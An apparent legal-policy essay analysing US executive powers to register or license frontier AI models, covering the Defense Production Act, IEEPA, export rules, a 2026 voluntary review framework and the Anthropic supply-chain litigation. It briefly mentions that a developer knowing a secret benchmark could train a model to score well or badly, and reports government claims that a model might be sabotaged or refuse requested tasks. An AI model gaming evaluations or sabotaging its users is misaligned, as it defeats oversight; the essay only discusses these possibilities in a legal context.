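President Biden used section 705 in a new way in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required Commerce to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, security measures, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time, though several have since.

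The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power, regardless of the cluster's purpose.

Commerce had begun collecting information by late January 2024, and that September BIS proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, American companies would tell BIS whether they planned a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months. BIS would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, and it would not have required them to get permission for anything.

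President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place, so a President could order similar reports again without a new statute, as long as the DPA remained in force.

No court ruled on the order's use of section 705. One common objection was that the DPA is "about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI considers this objection legally dubious, and it does seem misplaced, because a duty to report restricts very little and Congress expressly authorized industry studies. Another objection was that AI is not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one.

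Mehra's brief makes a more careful argument. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly" drew the reporting requirements from section 705, but argues that they had little connection with the DPA's purpose of securing materials for national defense, and quotes the order on fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content as evidence. Those passages come from the order's opening sections, though, and section 4.2 itself referred to national defense and critical infrastructure. Congress added the protection of critical infrastructure to the DPA's definition of "national defense" in the years after the September 11 attacks.

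Still, Mehra is right that the information has to serve the DPA, which makes a register of compute easier to defend legally than a register of test results. The President may order companies to prioritize military work, and using that power requires knowing which companies own large clusters. The results of a test for whether a model helps people build weapons have less to do with industrial capacity. To collect them, the government would have to argue that it needed them to protect infrastructure, and perhaps name the DPA power it might use in response.

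### Whether the DPA is in force

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the second in October and November 2025.

Congress ended that lapse by extending the Act to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense act then moved the expiration date to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law, moved it again to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law was signed on September 2. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* also lists four sections of the Act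 that never expire, and Section 705 is not among them.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Act a longer extension, until September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the DPA comes closer to a licensing power. Its priorities authority lets the government make a company perform a defense contract before its other work. Its allocations authority lets the President distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense and "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

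The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government could use these powers to create a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met BIS's requirements, or order companies that did not meet them to prioritize other work over training frontier models. The institute considers both uses unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

The required findings would be an obstacle to the first version. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing serious disruption and hardship in that market. Chips might well be scarce enough. But the findings concern shortages, and an official who wants to stop a training run because the model may be dangerous is trying to keep anyone from using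 chips for that purpose.

Past practice also favors a challenger, because the government has rarely used the allocations authority since the end of the Cold War. It did so in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, to keep scarce protective equipment from leaving the country, and it used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made. Both measures dealt with a shortage of goods, which a license to train a model would not. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably see a license based on Title I as a new power found in an old statute. Congress may also narrow the statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

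### IEEPA and the customers of cloud providers

IEEPA grants an express power to demand reports, as well as the powers to prohibit and license that survived the tariff ruling. Each still requires a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the transaction or property.

This matters most for cloud computing, because a foreign company can rent American chips without importing any. In January 2021, Trump used an existing emergency declaration over foreign cyberattacks to order the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order added a duty for providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with such attacks. Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024.

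Under the proposed rule, a provider would keep records of its foreign customers and their actual owners. Commerce could also forbid particular foreign customers from holding accounts or set conditions on their accounts. IEEPA therefore supplies all four licensing powers for foreign customers. An American developer would only have to show that it was American, since a provider must ask every customer to identify the foreign ones.

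The repeal of Biden's order removed the instruction to require reports on AI training. The customer-identity half of the rule has a firmer legal basis because it rests on Trump's 2021 order, which did not depend on Biden's. Commerce could try to support the training-report half with IEEPA's own reporting power, provided the reports had a real connection to the emergency over cyberattacks.

### Section 606(c)

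The Institute for Law & AI lists section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 among the less promising authorities. The section descends from the emergency clause in the Radio Act of 1912, which let the President close radio stations in war or disaster. The President may now suspend or amend the FCC's rules for "devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" after proclaiming a national emergency, and may also then close radio stations and some other devices.

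Read alone, the phrase about radiation would cover a data center, since every working chip gives off weak radio waves. The FCC already limits those emissions so that computers don't disturb radio reception. The President could loosen or tighten those limits in an emergency, but they don't govern who may train a model.

The President's power to close devices other than radio stations covers only those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added these words in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might navigate by American signals. Servers are not suitable for that use, so the section gives no useful power over compute. A reading broad enough to include them would also extend the President's authority to every phone and microwave oven in the country.

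### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 19, 2026 regulates data centers as a condition of exporting chips to them. The rule amends the Export Administration Regulations, so its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act and not from the Defense Production Act. The bureau says the rule covers "overseas data centers" that supply significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

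Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing such customers with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's figure is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a figure of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS combines the totals of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between two buildings.

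The rule's treatment of existing services shows the limits of the export power. A data center that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen to threaten future shipments because a data center that keeps renting out chips it already has is not obviously exporting or transferring anything. Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

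BIS has also used its licensing power to collect information. The new rule requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts chips for American-owned companies if the exporter files reports. In January 2026 BIS set terms for selling certain chips to China. An exporter must list the intended remote users in several countries and describe how the buyer checks its customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

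Reporting duties like these have a secure legal basis, because BIS could refuse the license altogether. They also produce a partial register of the world's compute, with a large gap for data centers in the United States. A Chinese company that rented chips in Texas would fall under the customer-identity rule instead.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose an American developer plans a run of 10^26 operations at a data center in Texas, on chips that each sustain 4 x 10^14 operations a second. The run requires 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). With half as many chips, the run would take 200 days.

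If the chips are H100s, their combined theoretical peak is about 2.9 x 10^19 operations a second, less than a third of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. The developer would have had to report the run, but the data center's owner would not have had to report the cluster. A cluster at the threshold would contain roughly 100,000 H100s and could finish the same run in a month. A register meant to identify large computing resources before anyone uses them would need a lower threshold.

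Suppose BIS has revived its 2024 proposal under section 705. The developer reports the planned run, and BIS asks about its security and test results. The developer discloses that a skilled thief could probably steal the weights, and that a smaller version of the model helped testers plan a cyberattack. BIS can ask for documents, take sworn testimony and inspect the data center. If the developer refuses, a court can order it to comply, and prosecutors can charge it.

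If the Secretary of Commerce read the developer's answers and ordered it not to start the training run until it had improved its security, he would exceed his authority under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The developer would have reported everything he asked for, and Congress did not make the run depend on his approval. If the developer started anyway, prosecutors would have a weaker case than they had against Zenith, which had broken the terms of a license that a statute required.

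The Secretary might rely on Title I. If the military needed the 29,000 chips, say to defend its networks, the government could place a priority order with the cloud company that rented them to the developer. The order would lawfully delay the run, though the developer could look for chips elsewhere. The government would have a harder time if the developer owned the chips and used them only for its own models, because BIS's regulations let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform. If the military had no use for the chips, the order would be a pretext.

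IEEPA would become relevant if, for example, a foreign fund owned a tenth of the data center. The President might be able to block the fund's dealings with the project if he had declared an emergency that covered the threat. He would need a much broader reading of the statute to stop the whole training run over a one-tenth stake. ECRA might let the Secretary keep the developer's foreign engineers away from controlled technology, or block the export of the finished weights, but the developer's American staff could still train the model.

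The example supports the claim that registration is legally safer than licensing, at least for the government. Section 705 plainly authorizes reports, and the developer has little reason to spend money contesting a reporting requirement. Under registration, though, delay hurts the government instead of the company. Intercity could not operate without a license, so every month of litigation hurt it. A registered developer can train its model while the government looks for a legal theory, and a 100-day run might well be over before a court ruled.

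But the register is safer only because it leaves the developer to decide whether to train. Even a rule that nobody could start training until 60 days after filing would forbid lawful activity for two months, and section 705 gives BIS no power to forbid anything. BIS would also lack the power to refuse a complete filing and treat the run as unregistered.

### What could still defeat a register

The indefinite length of the reporting duty is a weakness. BIS has usually used section 705 to survey an industry's condition at a single point in time, and the Institute for Law & AI calls Biden's requirement that companies report indefinitely unusual. The institute also notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected to using the section in peacetime to collect data from American companies, saying this would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of their owners and workers. A challenger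 could cite his remark and the old surveys as evidence of how the government used to understand its power, though the remark does not bind a court.

The text of section 705 supports the government's position, because it covers "reports and the keeping of such records", and companies keep records continuously. The major questions doctrine would probably not change the result, because a form that 15 companies fill in every quarter is far more limited than a vaccine rule for 84 million workers. That could change if the government used the filings to pressure developers into abandoning training runs, since a challenger could then argue that the register was in effect a license.

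Another requirement in section 705 may cause more trouble. The President must ensure that officials define the scope and purpose of each inquiry beforehand, and that no other agency already has adequate data. A permanent register "to monitor AI" would fit these requirements badly. BIS could reduce the risk by ordering a new survey each year with a stated defense purpose, such as finding out how much compute the military could use in a crisis.

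Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more people. The office can grant approval for no more than three years at a time. If BIS let its approval lapse, it could not penalize a company for failing to file.

The First Amendment could limit what BIS can ask. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The number of chips in a building is not controversial in that way. Asking a developer how dangerous it believes its model is would be closer to what the California law required, though BIS would keep the answer confidential, while California published the reports.

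The most immediate problem is that the DPA could expire on December 11. If Congress lets it lapse, BIS could cite the opening of section 705, which entitles the President to information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could reply that section 705 expires with most of the Act, and that there would be little of it left to enforce or administer.

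## Voluntary review, and how a challenge reaches a court

Between 1922 and 1925 Hoover ran broadcasting largely by agreement, through annual conferences whose recommendations his department wrote into licenses. Stations had a reason to go along, since a channel is only worth having if other stations stay off it. Hoover's lack of clear authority therefore mattered little until Zenith moved WJAZ to a wavelength he had not assigned it.

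After the Zenith ruling and Donovan's opinion, a station could keep its promise to stay on its channel, but its competitors could break theirs without penalty. Three years of broadcasters' consent had given Hoover no power to act against the first one to withdraw it.

President Trump's policy on reviewing frontier models also relies on consent. Developers may show the government a new model before they release it, but no federal statute requires it. AI companies gain less from each other's cooperation than broadcasters did, because a rival that skips the review doesn't interfere with anyone else's model. Any that take part probably do so because they want the government's goodwill or fear what it might otherwise do. Whether the system is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines.

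### What the executive order asks of developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's export order to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

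Officials also had to design a "voluntary framework" under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help select. The developer could run its own final tests during that period, so taking part need not delay a release by a month.

The order contains no penalty for developers that decline review. The NSA's designation also has no stated consequence for them, and they would not have to report anything, wait, or change their models.

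Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This disclaimer gives developers limited protection. An executive order cannot create a licensing power that Congress has not granted, so Trump gave up little by disclaiming one. The disclaimer also covers only section 3. Under section 5, agencies keep whatever authority they already have by law, and Lutnick claimed to be using such authority when he required a license for Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not have sued him for breaching the disclaimer, because section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

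### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, to carry out a different part of the order, as Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) explains. Under section 2(d), AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may work with the government to find and confirm vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first. Nobody reviews participants' models as a condition of release.

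Officials then went through the review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, and the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts the public did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing its models with foreign governments.

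The administration was also considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Early review would matter more for open models, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

The executive order sets no penalty for declining voluntary review, but the framework could add one, for example by favoring participants when agencies award contracts. Outsiders cannot check whether it does.

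### Why critics call it licensing

Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. The phrase would fit if developers believed they could not safely release a model without government approval, even though no law required it.

They have some reason to believe this. Lutnick's export order took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew what BIS could do. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had already threatened Anthropic in February over the terms of a military contract. Lawyers have also told their clients to expect more government involvement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government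 Review of AI Models* warned that participation may become an industry norm.

The administration can answer that the order makes review voluntary and expressly disclaims licensing. In the order's opening section, Trump criticized "overly burdensome regulation" and took credit for removing constraints on developers. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The Daily Signal reports two defenses of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

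Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute partly accepts the first defense, saying there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, but an attacker would learn nothing useful from how long the review lasts or what happens to companies that refuse it. The second defense is weaker still, because agencies often publish drafts of rules they expect to change.

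The framework's published terms include none of the four licensing powers. The evidence that it works like a license comes mainly from an export order and a contract dispute, both outside the framework. That evidence would be much stronger if the government punished a developer for declining the review.

### The ways into court

A developer that wanted to test the government's authority would need a recognized kind of lawsuit. Intercity asked for mandamus, while Zenith broke its license conditions and defended itself against the resulting prosecution. Both routes still exist, and there are now others.

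| Route | What the company must show | Main obstacle in an export case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandamus | The official has a duty and no discretion | ECRA gives the Secretary discretion |
| APA suit | A final agency action was unlawful or unreasonable | ECRA exempts export controls |
| Claim that an official acted outside all authority | The official broke a specific statutory prohibition | Few claims qualify |
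| Constitutional claim | The government violated the Constitution | Exceeding a statute is not enough |
| Defense to enforcement | The law does not cover what the company did | The company must risk the penalty first |

Most companies would prefer to sue under the APA, which lets someone harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside without violating it first. The court can consider whether Congress authorized the action, whether the agency followed the right procedure, and whether it gave sensible reasons.

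An agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A phone call asking a developer to wait two weeks probably meets neither condition, which would make voluntary review hard to challenge in court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an idea of when an agency's action is final enough to challenge in court. After Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, several departments, including Treasury and State, ordered their staff to do so. They called this "internal IT housekeeping", but Judge Rita Lin held that the orders were final because Anthropic had lost those agencies as customers. She ruled against Anthropic on the same claim against Commerce and four other agencies because their records did not show that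 they had finished deciding.

### The exemption for export controls

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would easily have met the finality requirement, because it imposed a license requirement at once and threatened penalties. But in section 4821 of title 50, Congress exempted functions carried out under ECRA from most of the APA, so BIS generally does not have to invite public comment on its export rules, and courts cannot use the APA to review them.

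The exemption also covers section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders except "as authorized by law". That rule is close to the principle on which Hoover lost. Anthropic won on section 558(b) in the California case, which did not involve export controls.

A challenger could argue that if ECRA did not authorize an order, the official was not acting under ECRA and the exemption does not apply. A court might hesitate to accept this, because every claim that BIS had exceeded the statute would then fall outside the exemption. But the exemption would still block complaints about BIS's procedure and reasoning.

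The D.C. Circuit took a stricter approach in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow restrictions for that reason. The court treated APA review as unavailable and asked only whether the department had plainly violated a clear statutory command. It refused to block the restrictions while the case continued.

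The exemption does not extend to other statutes that might support AI controls. IEEPA has no such exemption, and TikTok used the APA in 2020 to challenge the Commerce Department's restrictions under that statute. The DPA exempts regulations from the APA's procedures but not from its provisions on judicial review. An American developer could therefore get fuller judicial review of a requirement to report on its chips each quarter than of an export order that shut down its main product.

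### Claims outside the APA

A court can sometimes stop an official who has acted entirely outside their legal authority, even if no statute provides for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court narrowed the availability of such claims in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which Texas and a landowning company opposed a federal license to store nuclear waste in the state. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the official must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, and that the challenger must have no other adequate way to get review. He added that these claims rarely succeed.

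Hoover might well have beaten Intercity under this test, because the 1912 Act did not specifically prohibit him from refusing a qualified applicant. His lack of statutory authority, which weighed heavily against him in both radio cases, would not be enough for a challenger to win a claim of this kind today.

Anthropic would have had the same difficulty with its main argument against Lutnick, that letting a foreigner use a model is not an export, because that is a dispute about what a definition means. ECRA's bar on using the emerging-technology power against informational materials could have helped the company more, since it is at least a specific prohibition.

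Anthropic brought a claim of this general kind in California, arguing that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected it, although she accepted most of the company's other claims. Anthropic's passing mention of the procurement statutes was not enough to show that the President had clearly exceeded his powers. She also quoted *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his authority under a statute. A company therefore cannot avoid the limits in *NRC v. Texas* by calling a statutory complaint a constitutional one.

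Companies can still bring genuine constitutional claims. ECRA's exemption does not mention them, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Court would not read a statute as barring them unless Congress clearly said so. A company could claim that an order violated its freedom of speech, or that the government denied it due process by not giving it fair notice and a chance to respond.

Finally, a company could follow Zenith's example by ignoring the order and, if prosecuted, arguing that the law did not cover what it had done. The exemption should not prevent this, because prosecutors would still have to prove that an unlicensed export took place. But Zenith faced a $500 fine on each count, whereas a willful violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Few boards would choose to take that risk at short notice, and a customer's complaint, described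 in TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*, alleges that BIS gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

### The Legion case

The customer was Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that had built its platform around Fable 5. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, asked the judge to vacate Lutnick's order, and signaled that it would seek an injunction. MLex reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA. Anthropic was not a party, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

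Vacating an order is the usual remedy under the APA, so ECRA's exemption was an obstacle. Legion also needed standing, so it had to show a concrete injury that the government had caused and a court could remedy. It had lost access to a model its product depended on. But Lutnick had restricted only foreign users, and Anthropic itself had cut off the American ones.

The government could have argued that Anthropic caused Legion's injury, but this argument is not very convincing. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court let plaintiffs sue over injuries that result from other people's predictable reactions to government action. It was predictable that a company given almost no time to check its users' citizenship would shut everyone out.

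Legion would have had a harder time if Anthropic had held back the model under the voluntary framework. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been restricted sued the officials who had pressed the companies to act. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the companies had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before the officials got involved. AI developers also have their own reasons to delay a risky model. If a developer agrees to a delay the government suggested, its customers may have no way to challenge the delay.

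Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, a week after Legion sued. It is unclear where the suit stood as of early December 2026. The withdrawal left no order to vacate, so the government had a good argument that the case was moot, just as Intercity's case became moot when its station closed.

Courts do not always accept that a case is moot because the defendant has stopped on its own, since the defendant could start again once the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court held unanimously that his case was not moot, because the government had not ruled out relisting him for doing the same things. In another recent case, a Virginia judge worried that the administration might revive an abandoned "Anti-Weaponization Fund" in a different form, according to Law360's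 *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*.

Kessler's testimony in July would help Legion here, because he described the June order as a tool BIS still had. The government would reply that it lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments, so it had no reason to expect the same dispute again. Legion could answer that an 18-day order will always end before a court can rule on it. Judges make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for review, but Legion would have to show a reasonable chance that such an order would affect Legion itself again.

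### Secrecy

Legion knew about the order because Anthropic announced it. A customer cannot challenge an "is informed" letter it has never heard of. A company that received one could still have trouble finding out what evidence it was based on.

The classified benchmark raises a similar problem, because a developer might learn that the NSA had designated its model but not which results led to the decision. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which can remove evidence from a case and sometimes end it. The government recently used the privilege to defeat a suit alleging it had infringed a patent and copyrights covering identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

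A developer would be especially exposed to this risk if it argued that the NSA had overestimated its model's danger, because the benchmark results would be central to the case. A safer argument would be that Congress had not given the official the power he was using. A court can usually decide that from the statute and the order.

Some companies could have a defense because the framework is unpublished. Under section 552 of the APA, which ECRA's exemption leaves in force, an agency generally cannot penalize someone for violating a rule that it should have published but did not, unless that person knew the rule's terms. A start-up that had never seen the framework could rely on section 552 if an agency tried to punish it for not complying, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft probably could not.

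### Pressure without an order

Officials can pressure a company without issuing anything that a court could set aside. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), New York's chief financial regulator had allegedly told an insurer that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court unanimously let the group's First Amendment claim go forward. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use their powers to punish or suppress its speech.

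Courts distinguish a threat from persuasion by considering the official's wording, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. If an official urged a developer to join the voluntary framework and added that BIS had been taking an interest in its foreign customers, most of these factors would suggest a threat.

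But Vullo protects speech, so if the official only wanted to inspect the model, the developer would have to show that releasing a model, or refusing to hand it over early, counts as speech. A developer that the government had punished for publicly criticizing the framework would have a much easier case. Two courts disagreed in 2026 about which kind of punishment Anthropic had suffered in its dispute with the Department of War.

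### The supply-chain cases

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In late 2025 the Department of War asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

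Anthropic still refused. On February 27 Hegseth ordered the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department completed the designation in early March under two statutes. Anthropic could challenge the designation under section 3252 of title 10 in an ordinary APA suit, which it filed in California, but Congress required challenges under section 4713 of title 41 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit.

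Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security but found its explanation implausible. The department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by an official who was also negotiating the contract. The day after the department completed the designation, that official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

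The government also changed its reasons. It first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might sabotage a future update. Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing it, and that this retaliation violated the First Amendment. She also held that the department should have heard from Anthropic before designating it, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company.

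Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute by a 2–1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

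Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions on regulating AI. He also thought the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and then letting it contest them.

Differences in the wording of the two statutes explain some of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier with a security clearance is hard to describe as an adversary. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. But it also uses the word "maliciously", and the other acts it lists sound hostile. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said at oral argument that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Law & Crime, and she later dissented. Her reading seems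 more natural, because openly stating limits in a contract is very different from sabotage.

The rest of the disagreement is about deference. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models, while the majority asked whether the department could reasonably worry that Claude would not do what the department wanted. The same panel had refused to suspend the designation in April, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges interfering in military purchasing during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

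Applied to a license, the majority's approach would give an official very wide discretion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at oral argument. But every large model is hard to predict, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability were enough to justify refusing a license, an official could refuse one to any developer.

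The ruling is narrower than that because it concerns what the government buys. A customer may reject a product for reasons that would not justify banning it, and even Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers. Hegseth's boycott was more like a license requirement because it controlled dealings between private companies. Lin struck it down because no statute authorized it.

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify barring a defense contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

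On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

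Refusing a contract term is also much like declining a voluntary review. If the ruling stands, the government could cite it to argue that penalizing a developer for staying out of the framework does not punish speech. The request for rehearing was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

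## What an AI licensing statute would have to say

A new statute could end most of the disputes over Hoover's and Lutnick's powers, but only if Congress wrote those powers into it. Congress would also have to give the official who used them enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution.

### The clauses it would need

The statute should name the act that needs a license. If it required a license for "developing AI", a court would have to decide whether Congress meant training a model, releasing it, running it for foreign users or owning the chips. If Congress wants to cover remote use, the statute should say that letting someone send questions to a model requires a license.

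The statute would need to define "release" too, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. A court would probably not read "release" to include internal use unless the statute said so. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Congress should also decide whether a developer needs a new license every time it updates a model.

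Choosing which models to cover is harder. A developer can check a compute threshold before it starts training, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition would stay useful for longer, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until it had tested the finished product, and "could be modified" might include any capable model with public weights. In a prosecution, a court would resolve real doubt in the developer's favor, as Wilkerson did for Zenith. Congress could combine a compute threshold that applies automatically with a power to designate other models, where each designation takes effect only when the developer receives notice.

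The statute should expressly give the Secretary the power to refuse a license, and its wording will determine whether a developer gets one when the evidence is inconclusive. Congress could tell the Secretary to grant a license "if he finds that release would be safe", in which case a developer that cannot prove safety would not get one. If the statute instead said "unless he finds that release would be dangerous", the developer would get a license when neither safety nor danger could be proved. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so this choice could matter more than the list of factors. If the license might cover speech, Congress should put the burden of proof on the Secretary, because the Supreme Court put it on the film censors in Freedman.

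The statute should give a named official the power to make rules, since the 1912 Act mentioned further regulations without saying who would write them. It should also list the subjects that license conditions may cover, such as the security of model weights. An official who could attach any "appropriate" condition might use the license to bargain for something unrelated, like better terms on a government contract.

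Congress can expressly penalize breaches of license conditions, as the Radio Act of 1927 did. It should set a single penalty for each kind of breach so that no court has to choose between a small fine and a large one.

A deadline helps only if the statute specifies what happens when the official misses it. If the license then issues automatically, an understaffed office could end up licensing a dangerous model. If the application is denied automatically, the official can refuse it by doing nothing. Congress could let the official ask a court for one short extension and have the license issue if he doesn't get one.

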